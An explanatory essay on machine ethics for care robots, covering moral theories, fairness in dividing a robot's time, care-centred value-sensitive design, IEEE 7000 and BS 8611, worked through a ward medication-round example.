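# Giving robots a sense of fairness: moral scoring of actions and ethical design methods

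## What it means to give a robot moral judgement

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how machines can take moral considerations into account when they act. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists all work on it, and much of the practical work concerns care robots, which help old, ill or disabled people with everyday tasks such as eating, moving about and taking medicine. Demand for these robots comes from a shortage of care staff. Balalic, Sanderman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The expected benefits of using social robots* that the number of older adults who need care is growing quickly while staff numbers are not keeping pace. A robot can relieve staff only if it works without constant supervision, and it will then sometimes have to help one person before another or go against what somebody wants.

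One such robot might work on a care ward, where at nine in the morning it reminds residents to take their medicine. It can also fetch things, answer the call bell and message the nurse. Mr Hale, who is lucid and able to decide about his own treatment, refuses the diuretic he is due, a drug that makes the body pass more water. Three rooms along, Mrs Lind has rung her bell and is waiting for help. The robot can remind Mr Hale again, come back to him later, accept his refusal, message the nurse, or leave him and go to Mrs Lind.

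Both the refusal and the waiting in this scene are ordinary. For *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 staff, residents and relatives in Australia. The staff described refusals as a daily event and mentioned laxatives and diuretics most. One care worker remembered a man who skipped his diuretic on days when he was going out so that he wouldn't have to keep looking for a toilet. A resident had refused tablets because temporary staff had brought the wrong ones. A competent resident has the right to refuse, and does not necessarily owe anyone a reason. As for the waiting, Balalic and colleagues ran focus groups with 24 Dutch nursing-home professionals, one of whom described walking back and forth all day as each call interrupted the last. The same groups wanted a robot to take over medication reminders. Some machines are already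 close to this. ElliQ, a lamp-shaped home robot that Berlinger (2026) describes, keeps track of a user's medicines and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

Collision avoidance keeps the robot from running over Mr Hale's foot, but all five options pass that test, so it doesn't help the robot choose among them. A task list is slightly more useful because it can rank the reminder and the bell, but either order will be wrong on some mornings, since Mrs Lind may be ringing because she wants her cardigan or because she is on the floor. The list also has no entry for a refusal. A programmer could add a fixed rule, such as calling the doctor after three refusals. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) contrasts such rigid devices with a robot that takes account of what is at stake, and so reminds or calls neither too often nor too seldom. If Mr Hale refuses a laxative three times,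 that is usually his own business, but three refusals of a heart drug might not be. Having the robot stand still whenever a moral question comes up doesn't solve the problem either, because Mr Hale then goes without his drug and Mrs Lind goes without help.

### Safe machines and explicit moral agents

James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) provides the usual way to classify machines by their relation to morality. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. For example, a cash machine checks the customer's balance and limits daily withdrawals. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* illustrates the difference with knives. A steel knife can chop food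 or kill someone, while the plastic knife on an airline tray is deliberately blunt to make it harder to kill with.

Moor's third kind is the explicit ethical agent, which Misselhorn and others call an explicit moral agent. It represents moral considerations and uses them to choose what to do, including when they conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. People can build an explicit ethical agent without settling whether a robot could ever have those.

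If the ward robot only beeps at nine o'clock, it is an ethical impact agent. With a locked medicine drawer, a speed limit and a cap on the number of reminders, it becomes an implicit moral agent. It is an explicit moral agent only if it represents Mr Hale's right to decide, the harm a missed dose could do him and Mrs Lind's claim on its time, and chooses its next action by comparing them. Misselhorn likens this to a chess program, which represents the position on the board, works out the permissible moves and selects a promising one.

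One objection is that the programmers are the ones making the moral decisions. Misselhorn replies that nobody gives a chess program every move in advance, and that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional human player at Go, plays far better than the people who wrote it. This reply accounts for the moves but not for the aim of the game, which comes from the rulebook in chess but has to come from somebody on a ward. Misselhorn accepts something close to this, saying that such robots follow the moral norms people give them without reflecting on or challenging those norms.

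Designing a robot ethically and giving it moral judgement are two different jobs. For this reason, Moor's view that builders who aim only for implicit agents settle for too little seems too strong for many machines. In the first job, people make the moral decisions before the robot is switched on, including what it records, who can see the recordings, how it talks to residents and whether it pretends to have feelings. In the second, the robot has to weigh considerations while it works. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, encountered both in a pilot study of Sava, a humanoid robot for conversation and emotional support, with 11 older adults and 9 care partners. Participants worried about patronising language, and the researchers argue that the robot's language model should run offline to protect private data. Designers can address both concerns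 before the robot is used, but questions such as which of two conflicting commands to follow, or whether to offer medicine that the patient has not asked for, arise only while it is working.

A pill dispenser with a timer needs the first job done but can do without the second. The ward robot could do without it too, if the home sent every bell to a human and had the robot pass every refusal to the nurse. This is a respectable design, and people who object to robots making any moral decisions would stop there, but it would interrupt the nurse at each refusal. The opposite failure is possible too. Christopher Cloos proposed a home robot, the Utilibot, that would track its user's pulse, blood pressure and much else in order to choose whatever action best served that person's health. Misselhorn observes that the proposal does not address how this recording fits with the user's privacy.

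Being competent to make a decision is not enough to establish that a robot should make it. Moor gives the example of a robot that could choose someone's dinner perfectly well, though the person would still, with good reason, prefer to decide.

### Three theories and a list of duties

An explicit moral agent needs moral considerations, which can come from the three main traditions of moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) compares these traditions using the case of someone who plainly needs help. Consequentialists judge actions by their results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, would help because helping produces the most well-being. Duty ethicists, or deontologists, would help because a moral rule requires it. Virtue ethicists start from good character and would help because helping is kind.

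All three agree about that person, but they can disagree about Mr Hale. For a utilitarian, his refusal matters through its effects, such as his annoyance if the robot keeps pressing him or his trouble later if it gives up. For a duty ethicist, the refusal can matter in itself, even when the tablet would do him good. A virtue ethicist would ask what a kind and patient carer would do, and would rely on practical wisdom, which includes the ability to see which features of a situation matter most. The virtue approach is the hardest of the three to program. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the literature does not yet contain a detailed specification of practical wisdom.

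Utilitarianism is the easiest moral theory to program because it already resembles arithmetic. The robot adds up the pleasure each action would produce, subtracts the displeasure, and takes the action with the highest total. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, tried this approach first and then moved away from it. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they grant that utilitarianism shows a plausible moral theory can be computed, but say it has difficulty with justice and can justify sacrificing one person to the interests of the majority.

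A good deal of work on care robots starts from the ideas of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) argued that we have several duties, with no single principle behind them all. Each is a prima facie duty, which means it holds unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and comes across an accident on the way ought to stop and help. The promise still counts, but helping counts for more. Ross's list, which he did not claim was complete, contains fidelity (keeping promises), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others).

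Ross's view can differ from utilitarianism even in a small decision on the ward. Suppose the robot told Mrs Lind that it would be back, and going to her would do exactly as much good as staying with Mr Hale. A utilitarian who counts only that good would have no reason to prefer either patient. On Ross's view, the robot should go to Mrs Lind because it said it would return.

Ross took non-maleficence to be more binding than beneficence, since people do not generally think it justifiable to steal from one person to give alms to another. But when duties conflict, he held, and someone has seen the considerations for and against an act, "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion". He compared the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is on the whole. People can make such judgements without a principle, but a robot, as Misselhorn notes, cannot fall back on intuition and needs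 a decision principle. Anyone who programs Ross's ethics therefore has to add a principle that Ross thought did not exist.

Medicine has a shorter list, from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* sets out their four principles as obligations: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Respect for autonomy means not placing controlling constraints on people's choices, but it also includes giving them information and checking that they understand it. So the robot might properly ask Mr Hale whether he knows what the tablet is for, and still accept his refusal. Non-maleficence forbids inflicting harm, while beneficence requires doing good and preventing and removing harm.

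Beauchamp and Childress classify preventing harm as part of beneficence. In Scientific American, the Andersons instead describe non-maleficence as preventing harm, so a robot violates it merely by ignoring a resident in distress. Ross ranks non-maleficence as stricter than beneficence, so anyone who accepts both his ranking and the Andersons' description gives a missed dose more weight because of how it is classified.

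### What counts as fair

The Andersons built a medication-reminder robot that balanced the benefit of the drug, the harm of missing it and the patient's autonomy. It had no duty of justice and hardly needed one, because it dealt with only one patient. The ward robot does need one, because Mrs Lind is also waiting for its help. Distributive fairness is fairness in how a good, here the robot's time, is divided among people, and there are at least four rules for dividing it.

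The simplest rule is equal shares. In another of the Andersons' examples, two residents want the television remote at eleven o'clock, and the robot gives it to the one who did not get her programme the day before. To take turns like this, the robot needs a record of who had the last one. A second rule gives most to those who need it most. If Mrs Lind has fallen, she comes first even if the robot spent an hour with her yesterday and five minutes with Mr Hale. According to *The principle of respect for autonomy*, Beauchamp and Childress discuss theories of justice that appeal to need and equality, and propose an enforceable right to a decent minimum of health care.

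The other two rules depend on what people have done in the past. Sharing by contribution favours whoever has put in the most, such as a resident who pays for a more expensive room. Sharing by desert follows moral merit. This is what Ross meant by justice, which he described as a duty to prevent or upset any distribution of happiness that does not match the merit of the people concerned. Desert seems out of place on a ward, where a resident who is rude to everyone has the same claim to a glass of water as the rest.

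Freedom from discrimination differs from these rules because it limits the reasons and side effects that any of them may have. The robot might serve residents strictly by need but still have trouble understanding one resident's accent, so she has to ask three times and always waits longest. This is unfair even though nobody chose it. An instruction to "be fair" therefore gives a programmer very little guidance until someone specifies which kind of fairness is meant.

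### What a morally competent robot has to be able to do

Even if a robot's builders have settled on the right principles, the robot still has to recognize when they apply. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) approaches the problem from psychology and lists five elements of moral competence.

The first is a system of norms, a community's shared expectations about what one should or should not do in a given setting. Norms depend heavily on context (a loud voice is fine in the dayroom but not in the corridor at night), change over time, and shift in order of importance from one situation to the next. The second is a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, violations, and responses such as blaming or forgiving.

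The third element is moral cognition and affect, which involves detecting that something has gone wrong and judging who is responsible, how far and why. Malle and Scheutz use the example of a woman who leaves a shop with a T-shirt she has not paid for. It was theft if she took it because she needed a shirt, but a mistake if she forgot to take it off in the fitting room. Similarly, a tablet on the ward floor may have slipped out of Mr Hale's fingers, or he may have thrown it there, as some residents do according to their neighbours in the study by Garratt and colleagues. He needs another tablet if he dropped it, but if he threw it, he has refused it. Malle and Scheutz doubt that a robot has to feel anything to judge well, though they expect people to take offence at a moral judgement delivered coldly.

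Having the third element does not guarantee the fourth, moral decision and action. Young children, for example, are good at spotting broken rules but often bad at fitting rules into their own plans. The fifth element, moral communication, includes explaining one's own actions. People expect reasons for what a robot did on purpose ("Mrs Lind had fallen") and causes for what it did by accident ("the lift was blocked").

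A robot can have some of these elements without the others. One that reliably detects violations might be useful as a monitor long before anyone should trust it to make decisions. Malle and Scheutz acknowledge that their list describes what ordinary people expect of one another, not what true moral competence is, so a robot could explain itself well to Mr Hale and still have made the wrong choice.

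Misselhorn describes three broad ways to give a machine moral capacities. In the top-down approach, builders write in a principle, and the robot combines it with facts about the situation to derive what to do. The difficulty is applying an abstract principle to a particular case, such as Mr Hale's. In the bottom-up approach, the robot learns from examples of human moral judgement. This copes better with detail, but it makes the robot's behaviour hard to predict or explain, and the results depend on whose behaviour supplies the examples. According to the systematic review *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, care workers sometimes persist with a medicine whether or not the resident is competent to refuse it, and a robot trained on what they do would learn to persist as well. In the hybrid approach, builders fix a set of values in advance and let the robot learn how to apply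 or weigh them in a particular setting. Misselhorn prefers this approach for care, but allows that no approach is best everywhere. Someone still has to find out which values a hybrid robot should start with.

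## Finding out which values a care task depends on

One way to find out which values a care task depends on is to watch how people care for each other now, and then work out what would change if a robot did part of the work. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe turned this idea into a step-by-step method called care-centred value-sensitive design. It grew out of value-sensitive design, in which designers of computer systems consider ethical and social values throughout a project. Critics complained that the older approach gave designers no grounds for choosing one set of values over another. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, van Wynsberghe (2016) bases that choice on care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities.

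The values come from the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divided care into four stages and matched each with a quality that makes it good. Noticing that someone needs care takes attentiveness, taking on the job of meeting the need takes responsibility, and doing the work well takes competence. In the last stage, the person receiving care reacts, and the carer learns from the reaction whether the care worked. Tronto calls the quality for this stage responsiveness, though van Wynsberghe often writes "reciprocity". A carer who hands Mr Hale the right tablet and leaves before he can say that it makes him dizzy has been competent but not responsive.

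Van Wynsberghe describes the method as concerning the ethics of designers, users and regulators, not the robot's. A team that wants to build an explicit moral agent can still use it, since somebody has to decide what the agent will take into account.

### The six steps

An ethicist and a roboticist work through the steps together. They describe every situation under the same five headings: the context (a hospital ward, a nursing home, a private house), the care practice (lifting, bathing, feeding), the people and equipment involved, the type of robot, and how Tronto's four elements appear. The type depends on whether the robot's assigned role is to assist a carer, enable someone to do more, or replace the carer.

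| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the practice without the robot | Visits to the place and published research | A detailed account of who does what, where and how |
| 2. Analyse its values | The account from step 1 | A picture of each person's role and of how the four elements appear |
| 3. Describe the robot | A prototype, or the team's ideas for one | Its capabilities, its appearance and the human input it needs |
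| 4. Describe the practice with the robot | Observation, or informed imagination if there is no robot yet | One scenario for each design |
| 5. Compare the scenarios | The results of steps 2 and 4 | Changes in roles, relationships and the four elements |
| 6. Make recommendations | The comparison | Changes to the design, or rules for using the robot |

In step 2, the team has to describe the practice as it is, including its faults, because otherwise they would compare the robot with an ideal carer who doesn't exist. In step 5, van Wynsberghe pays particular attention to the exchange between the carer and the person receiving care. A robot may leave that exchange unchanged, improve it, damage it or, if it is intelligent enough, become a partner in it. The team can repeat steps 3 to 6 with each new prototype. It helps to start early, while the team can still change how much the robot does on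 its own, because only small adjustments may be possible late in a project.

This method applies to a robot only if the practice it is used in responds to a need and the one in need takes part intentionally. This excludes vacuuming, because a floor has no intentions, but van Wynsberghe includes a milking robot, because the cow walks up to it for relief. She also says that infants and people in comas cannot take part in this way, although they need and deserve care. The same reasoning could exclude a resident whose dementia is so advanced that she can no longer show whether she has had enough to drink, even though she is one of the people a badly designed care robot could harm most.

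### Lifting a patient

In *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, van Wynsberghe's main case for comparing robots is lifting a nursing-home patient from bed to chair. The comparison starts with an ordinary mechanical lift, which a nurse operates by remote control. The nurse doesn't touch the patient, and the two can't make eye contact because the patient is high up and the nurse is watching the remote. So it is already unclear whether the nurse is attending to the patient or the machine. The lift is physically competent, since it gets the angle, speed and duration right, but it has no social skills. Some responsiveness remains because the nurse is there to judge when the patient is safely down.

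Two robots might take over the lifting. RI-MAN, from the Japanese research institute Riken, lifts people autonomously. HAL, from the company Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a nurse wears to take some of the weight.

With RI-MAN, all four elements pass to the robot. Patients get no human touch or eye contact, and any trust they develop is in a machine. With HAL, attentiveness and responsiveness stay between the nurse and the patient, while the nurse and the exoskeleton share competence and responsibility. Van Wynsberghe therefore favours HAL in hospitals and nursing homes, where patients need to trust the people who look after them. A patient who trusts the nurse is more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take medicine. She allows that RI-MAN might suit a private home.

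This argument depends on the prediction that patients will trust nurses less after a robot has lifted them, but the comparison includes no data on this. It also depends on what the robot replaces. RI-MAN takes away a good deal of human contact if two nurses have been lifting the patient by hand. If they have been using the mechanical lift, most of that contact is already gone, and HAL would bring some of it back.

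### Tasks done for their result and tasks done for their own sake

Some patients would still choose RI-MAN, perhaps for good reasons. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) explain why in *When Should We Use Care Robots?* Their nature-of-activities approach starts from the point of an activity. Driving and surgery are mainly goal-directed, because people do them to reach a place or to restore someone's health. Other activities are practice-oriented, meaning much of the point lies in doing them. Spending an evening with friends is one example. Reading a novel is another, since a plot summary would deliver the story faster but would be a poor substitute for the book.

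Care usually has both kinds of purpose. Lifting gets someone into a wheelchair, but it also gives the carer a chance to talk to the patient and check their physical condition. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both descriptions legitimate, so they would generally let patients decide which matters more to them. A woman who sees lifting as transport may prefer a machine that lets her manage without a carer, while another may value the contact and refuse the robot even if it is safer.

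Staff in a nursing home can't follow every preference, because many people depend on the same routines. The choice between a human and a robot also has to be a real one. If a home buys lifting robots to save on wages, residents who wanted a human may find that none is available.

In other tasks, designers can physically separate the part that is done only for its result. Nurses on children's cancer wards collect urine samples to test for toxins left by chemotherapy. The toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often don't have time to put on protective clothing. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* (van Wynsberghe, 2013) proposed a robot, the "wee-bot", to collect the samples. It drives to the child's room, where a nurse must confirm that they are present before it continues. It takes the sample from the toilet or a waste bin, never from the child's body, and brings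 it out to the nurse. The nurse then decides whether to send the robot to the laboratory or have it do the test itself, and remains responsible for getting the result to the cancer specialist.

The wee-bot protects the nurse's health but doesn't save the nurse a trip. A short-staffed hospital would therefore be tempted to switch off the presence check, which keeps the nurse connected to the child.

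### The nine o'clock round

For the ward robot, a researcher carrying out step 1 would follow the morning medicine round for several days before any robot arrives. They would record who is there (the residents, a care worker with a trolley, the nurse in charge, perhaps a visiting daughter) and what else is happening at nine o'clock.

In step 2, attentiveness might be the care worker noticing that Mr Hale already has his coat on and guessing that he is refusing the diuretic because he is going out. Responsibility lies with the nurse, who decides whether a refusal is serious enough to call the doctor. Competence includes bringing the right tablets. Responsiveness might be an offer to come back after lunch. The researcher would also write down failures, such as a care worker who keeps pressing a resident to take a tablet, or Mrs Lind's bell going unanswered for the whole round.

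Suppose the team then considers three designs. The first robot does the whole round and handles refusals itself. The second gives the reminders and passes each refusal to the nurse. The third leaves medicines to the care worker and meanwhile answers bells and fetches things.

The first design frees the most staff time, but the care worker is no longer there to notice the coat. The second keeps the nurse responsible, but if the message is only "refused", the nurse still has to go and find out why. The third preserves the conversation with Mr Hale and gets Mrs Lind her cardigan sooner, but if she has fallen, the robot can only call for help.

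The nature-of-activities approach supports the third design up to a point. Fetching a cardigan is almost entirely about the result, while talking to Mr Hale about his refusal isn't. Handing over the tablet is harder to classify because it looks like a delivery but is also when the care worker sees the coat. The team therefore can't separate it from the rest of the care work as easily as they can separate delivering the urine sample.

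The team could try giving the robot a camera and software that recognises coats. According to *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, this would not be attentiveness in Tronto's sense, because that involves treating another person's need as a moral claim on oneself, and a robot only detects cues and responds to them. A designer can accept that and still fit the camera, provided that the information goes to someone who can be attentive.

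The team might recommend building the third robot, or building the second and having it ask Mr Hale whether he wants to give a reason. It could report a refused heart drug at once and save the laxatives for the end of the round. Another team could look at the same comparison, care more about staff time and choose the first robot. Van Wynsberghe presents care ethics as a starting point for moral analysis, not an equation for solving a dilemma. The six steps can therefore show what Mr Hale and Mrs Lind each stand to lose without settling whom the robot should help first.

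### One delivery robot on two wards

A description of one ward may be a poor guide to the next. In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital that used TUG, a box-like delivery robot made by Aethon that finds its own way through corridors and lifts and announces its deliveries. They found large differences between the hospital's medical and post-natal units. The article *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes a worker on the post-natal ward who called TUG "my buddy". On the cancer ward, staff found the robot extremely annoying and complained that it couldn't tell whether it had come at a good time.

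Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* attributes the wards' different reactions mainly to working conditions rather than to the robot. Post-natal staff faced fewer critical situations and had fewer tasks to manage at once, and a maintenance worker was always available to load the linen. Because the wards differed in so many ways, a study of one hospital can't establish which difference mattered most. It does show that staff may welcome or resent the same behaviour depending on what they are doing when the robot arrives. A message about Mr Hale's refusal might be a nuisance to the nurse at nine, in the middle of the round, but useful at half past nine.

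### What engineers found missing

*From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a Delft University of Technology thesis, describes the most detailed attempt to use the method in a company. Landuyt joined Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch robotics firm with a background in nuclear work and remote-controlled machines. The aim was to get a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with two arms, to move along hospital and care-home corridors without disturbing people.

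The engineers interviewed wanted to help patients, but they didn't know how to turn a word like "attentiveness" into code. This suggested that Landuyt's initial suspicion, that engineers neglect ethics because they don't care enough about it, was wrong. One engineer observed that it is much easier to measure how many kilograms a robot can lift than what a patient experiences. Another said that the method offered "limited guidance for day-to-day development behavior". The problem occurs between steps 3 and 4, where the team goes straight from describing a robot to describing the ward with the robot on it. Engineers spend most of a project between these steps, usually adapting software that somebody else wrote for another purpose.

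Engineers and care staff also meant different things by the same words. For the nurses, attentiveness involved reading a patient's body, while one engineer described it as a sensor that sends an alarm when the patient gets out of bed. Responsiveness meant to care staff that patients felt heard, and to engineers that a button clicked when pressed.

Landuyt's main addition is a value hierarchy, adapted from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, that links each value to a norm and each norm to a technical requirement. For example, the value of responsiveness leads to the norm that people should be able to tell from the robot's movement where it is going. This norm requires navigation software that signals which side the robot will pass on. Landuyt also added a development phase, in which engineers document their compromises as they make them, and a separate evaluation for each setting.

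The hierarchy affected how the robot moves. Landuyt judged that the standard navigation software, Nav2, couldn't meet the requirement, and adapted a planner that scores 250 possible paths 20 times a second. TIAGo can also slide sideways, which is efficient but doesn't show people where it is heading, so Landuyt made it turn first.

In the code that Landuyt inherited for the new planner, keeping consistently to one side of a person had a weight of 11 (entered as minus 11, because lower scores are better in this planner), and progress towards the destination had a weight of 2. Landuyt concludes that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency, but this is true only if the two quantities have similar ranges. Either way, a programmer had made an ethical trade-off in code that care staff would never see.

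Landuyt then asked 20 people to compare the planners in a busy hallway, a narrow passage and an emergency. In the first two scenes, hospital participants strongly preferred Nav2 because it kept to its path and was predictable, even though it moved much more roughly. Its typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 12 to 14 metres per second cubed, against 3 to 4 for the new planner. Care-home participants preferred the new planner, which moved aside for residents, and found Nav2 unresponsive when it stopped and waited. In the emergency, both groups overwhelmingly chose the new planner.

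Landuyt infers that no single navigation style suits both hospitals and care homes. This is plausible and fits what happened with TUG, but the comparison was uneven. Nav2 planned its route around the building's walls, while the new planner dealt mainly with people nearby and had trouble with walls. Hospital staff may therefore have disliked the robot's clumsiness rather than its politeness. The simulated people also walked along fixed paths and never reacted to the robot, so the simulation couldn't test the mutual adjustment that responsiveness involves. The thesis also contradicts itself about the safety margin around obstacles, recommending a narrow one for hospitals and a wide one for care homes in one place, and the opposite in another.

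### Who takes part and whose values win

The results of steps 1 and 2 depend heavily on whom the researcher talks to, and van Wynsberghe's six steps include no rule for choosing them. In *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues, 2024), an Austrian care provider recruited the residents. Ward leaders screened them using cognitive test scores and their own judgement, because the workshops weren't suitable for people with moderate or severe dementia, though people with dementia are one of the main groups in these homes. Seven care workers and three residents took part, all of them women, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings mostly reflect the care workers' views. Landuyt's 20 participants included seven care workers, three engineers and three managers, but only two people classed as users or their representatives.

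A lucid resident like Mr Hale could take part in such a study, but the neighbour who can no longer ask for a drink probably couldn't. The designers would learn about her needs only through staff, who have interests of their own. Those interests also matter. Vetter and colleagues let participants describe good care in their own words, without starting from Tronto's categories, and one theme was care workers looking after themselves, which none of the four elements obviously covers. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* proposes extending the method in a similar way, to account for carers' emotional work and the risk that others exploit it.

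People's choices may also differ from the values they state. Landuyt's interviewees talked a lot about patients' autonomy, but in the emergency scene most participants chose the planner that prioritized keeping traffic moving through the corridor.

When participants disagree, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would usually defer to the patient. This works well for lifting, where the decision mainly concerns one person's body. It doesn't help when Mr Hale and Mrs Lind both want the robot at nine o'clock. Landuyt's solution of separate settings for separate institutions doesn't help here either, because both residents live on the same corridor.

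There is little evidence yet that the method changes the robots people build. The wee-bot is hypothetical. In 2024 Vetter and colleagues knew of no empirical study that had followed the method, and their own study produced six short fictional scenes about care robots, intended to start discussion before any design work. Landuyt's thesis did lead to a different planner and a robot that turns before it moves. But Landuyt wrote much of that software and judged the method's usefulness largely from informal conversations with colleagues. No second team built the same robot without the method, so it is hard to know how much of the result came from the method rather than from having someone in the office who cared about it.

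## Turning values into requirements and assessing ethical risks

Testers can check whether the ward robot respects residents' privacy only after someone decides what would count as a failure. For example, the robot could fail if a visitor two metres away can tell which medicine it has brought Mr Hale. Landuyt took this kind of step for one robot's navigation software, translating the value into a norm and then the norm into a technical requirement. IEEE 7000, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a longer process that an organisation can follow for any system it builds.

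### From privacy to a testable requirement

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, lists five processes in order: exploring the context, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, designing around ethical risks, and managing transparency.

The team begins by describing how and where the system will operate and whom it will affect. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) shows why this should come before any ready-made list of values. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group read a list of values that included privacy, and picked privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group visited the shop without reading the list and learned that customers cared most about getting help on the spot, and would share their location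 in return. The visit may explain this difference as well as the missing list does.

To elicit values, the team and a broad group of stakeholders answer a question from each of the three main moral theories. The utilitarian question is which values the system would help or harm if it were used at scale. The virtue ethics question is how it would affect people's character in the long term. The duty ethics question is which principles team members think society must keep. On the ward, the answers might be fewer missed doses, care workers who no longer notice a resident's coat, and the right to refuse a tablet. If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question drawn from it.

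Identifying the values a product affects produces long lists. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, students found 54 possible value violations and 63 values that the platform might promote. The design team sorts such a list into core values, which people want for their own sake, and value qualities, which are the forms those values take in a given setting. For example, privacy is a core value, and informed consent is one of its qualities. Stakeholders rarely think of every quality, so the team adds missing ones from law and philosophy.

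Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They have to consider, among other things, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means and whether its leaders can take personal responsibility for the ranking. They also check it against existing laws and guidelines, which in the fashion shop might move privacy back above helpfulness. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the method does not treat core values as trade-offs. Avoiding trade-offs is harder in practice, because on a ward, for example, putting autonomy above safety doesn't settle how much danger to accept for the sake of a minor choice.

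In the third process, the team writes an ethical value requirement for each quality. For informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that users should be able to consent easily, using information they can reach instantly and understand without expertise. The team can add numerical thresholds to test against. In the fourth process, the team identifies threats, the standard's term for anything that could stop the system from meeting a requirement, and designs a control for each one. Where health or security is at stake, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and records the risk that remains.

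In an invented example for the ward robot, the core value is privacy and the quality is confidentiality about treatment. The requirement is that only the resident and authorised staff can learn from the robot what medicine the resident takes. One threat is that the robot names the drug aloud in the dayroom, and the control is to leave the name out unless the resident asks. To test the control, listeners stand two metres away during 50 staged reminders and try to identify the drug. The team numbers each item in this chain and enters it in the Value Register, so an engineer who later wants to remove the control can see what it is for.

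Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the machine. The fashion shop needs enough staff to answer the calls its app produces, and the ward needs a nurse with time to read the robot's messages. The last process, transparency management, covers what the organisation tells stakeholders about how it dealt with their concerns.

A robot could pass all 50 trials while the company that supplies its speech recognition keeps recordings of Mr Hale's voice. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore want suppliers to open their systems to the team, though they acknowledge that suppliers often won't. The timing of the work also matters. At one telemedicine company, managers had already fixed the purpose of the business when the work started, and they were reluctant to change it.

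### What counts as an ethical hazard

Engineers who already assess physical dangers may find BS 8611 more familiar. The British Standards Institution (BSI) first published this guide to the ethical design of robots in 2016. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), defines ethical hazards to include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, covers dangers such as battery charging and robot motion but no ethical hazards.

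In the 2016 edition, an ethical harm is anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk combines the probability of the harm with the frequency and severity of people's exposure to the hazard. An affectionate voice would be a hazard in the ward robot, and the harm would occur if Mrs Lind came to believe the robot was fond of her and took tablets to please it.

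An assessor identifies the hazards and the people they could affect, analyses the risks, and looks for ways to reduce them. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) describes the 2016 edition's order of preference for these measures. Designers should first try to make the robot inherently ethical, and add safeguards where this isn't practicable. To protect privacy, they could build the ward robot without a camera or, if it needs one, fit a shutter. A notice on the wall is a weaker measure, especially since, according to the guide, some users can't read or understand warnings.

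Designers should make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and no higher than if a human did the same thing. The human benchmark can allow bad practice. If care workers on a ward routinely pressure residents who refuse, a robot that applies no more pressure than they do would meet it. The robot may also repeat the same mistake in every room.

For the 2023 edition, BSI revised the table of hazards, the ethical guidelines and the clause on verification. The other changes were editorial, so the principles for reducing risk are probably much the same. BSI warns that the mitigations it proposes may not be enough in every scenario.

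### A robot teddy bear

In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) used the 2016 edition to assess an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an online chatbot and motorised limbs for crawling. The bear recognises its owner, tells stories and sings. Parents can also use it to mind a child remotely by watching, listening and speaking through it.

They listed 13 hazards under four headings (physical, psychological, privacy and security, environmental), graded each high, medium or low, and proposed a mitigation for each. Somebody might trip over the bear, so it should make a crawling sound. A child might play with it obsessively and neglect her family, so it could announce that it needs to sleep. She might also believe that it has feelings for her, so the chatbot should avoid remarks such as "I like you". The last two mitigations conflict, because a bear that says it needs sleep can seem to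 have feelings.

The bear's child-minding function was the most problematic. A child might tell the bear a secret without realising that her parents were listening, or confide in it hoping they were listening when they weren't. Parents might also come to depend on the bear to look after her. Winfield and Winkle graded both hazards high and recommended removing the function because of the parents' reliance on it, which would also end the child's confusion about who was listening.

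They gave the same grade to two other hazards: weak security and the lack of records for investigating an accident. In those cases they kept the bear's internet connection and proposed encryption and a secure data logger. So the grade alone didn't determine the response. They also had to judge how bad the consequences would be and whether a mitigation would be enough. The letter grades, which they describe as showing likelihood, don't record either judgement.

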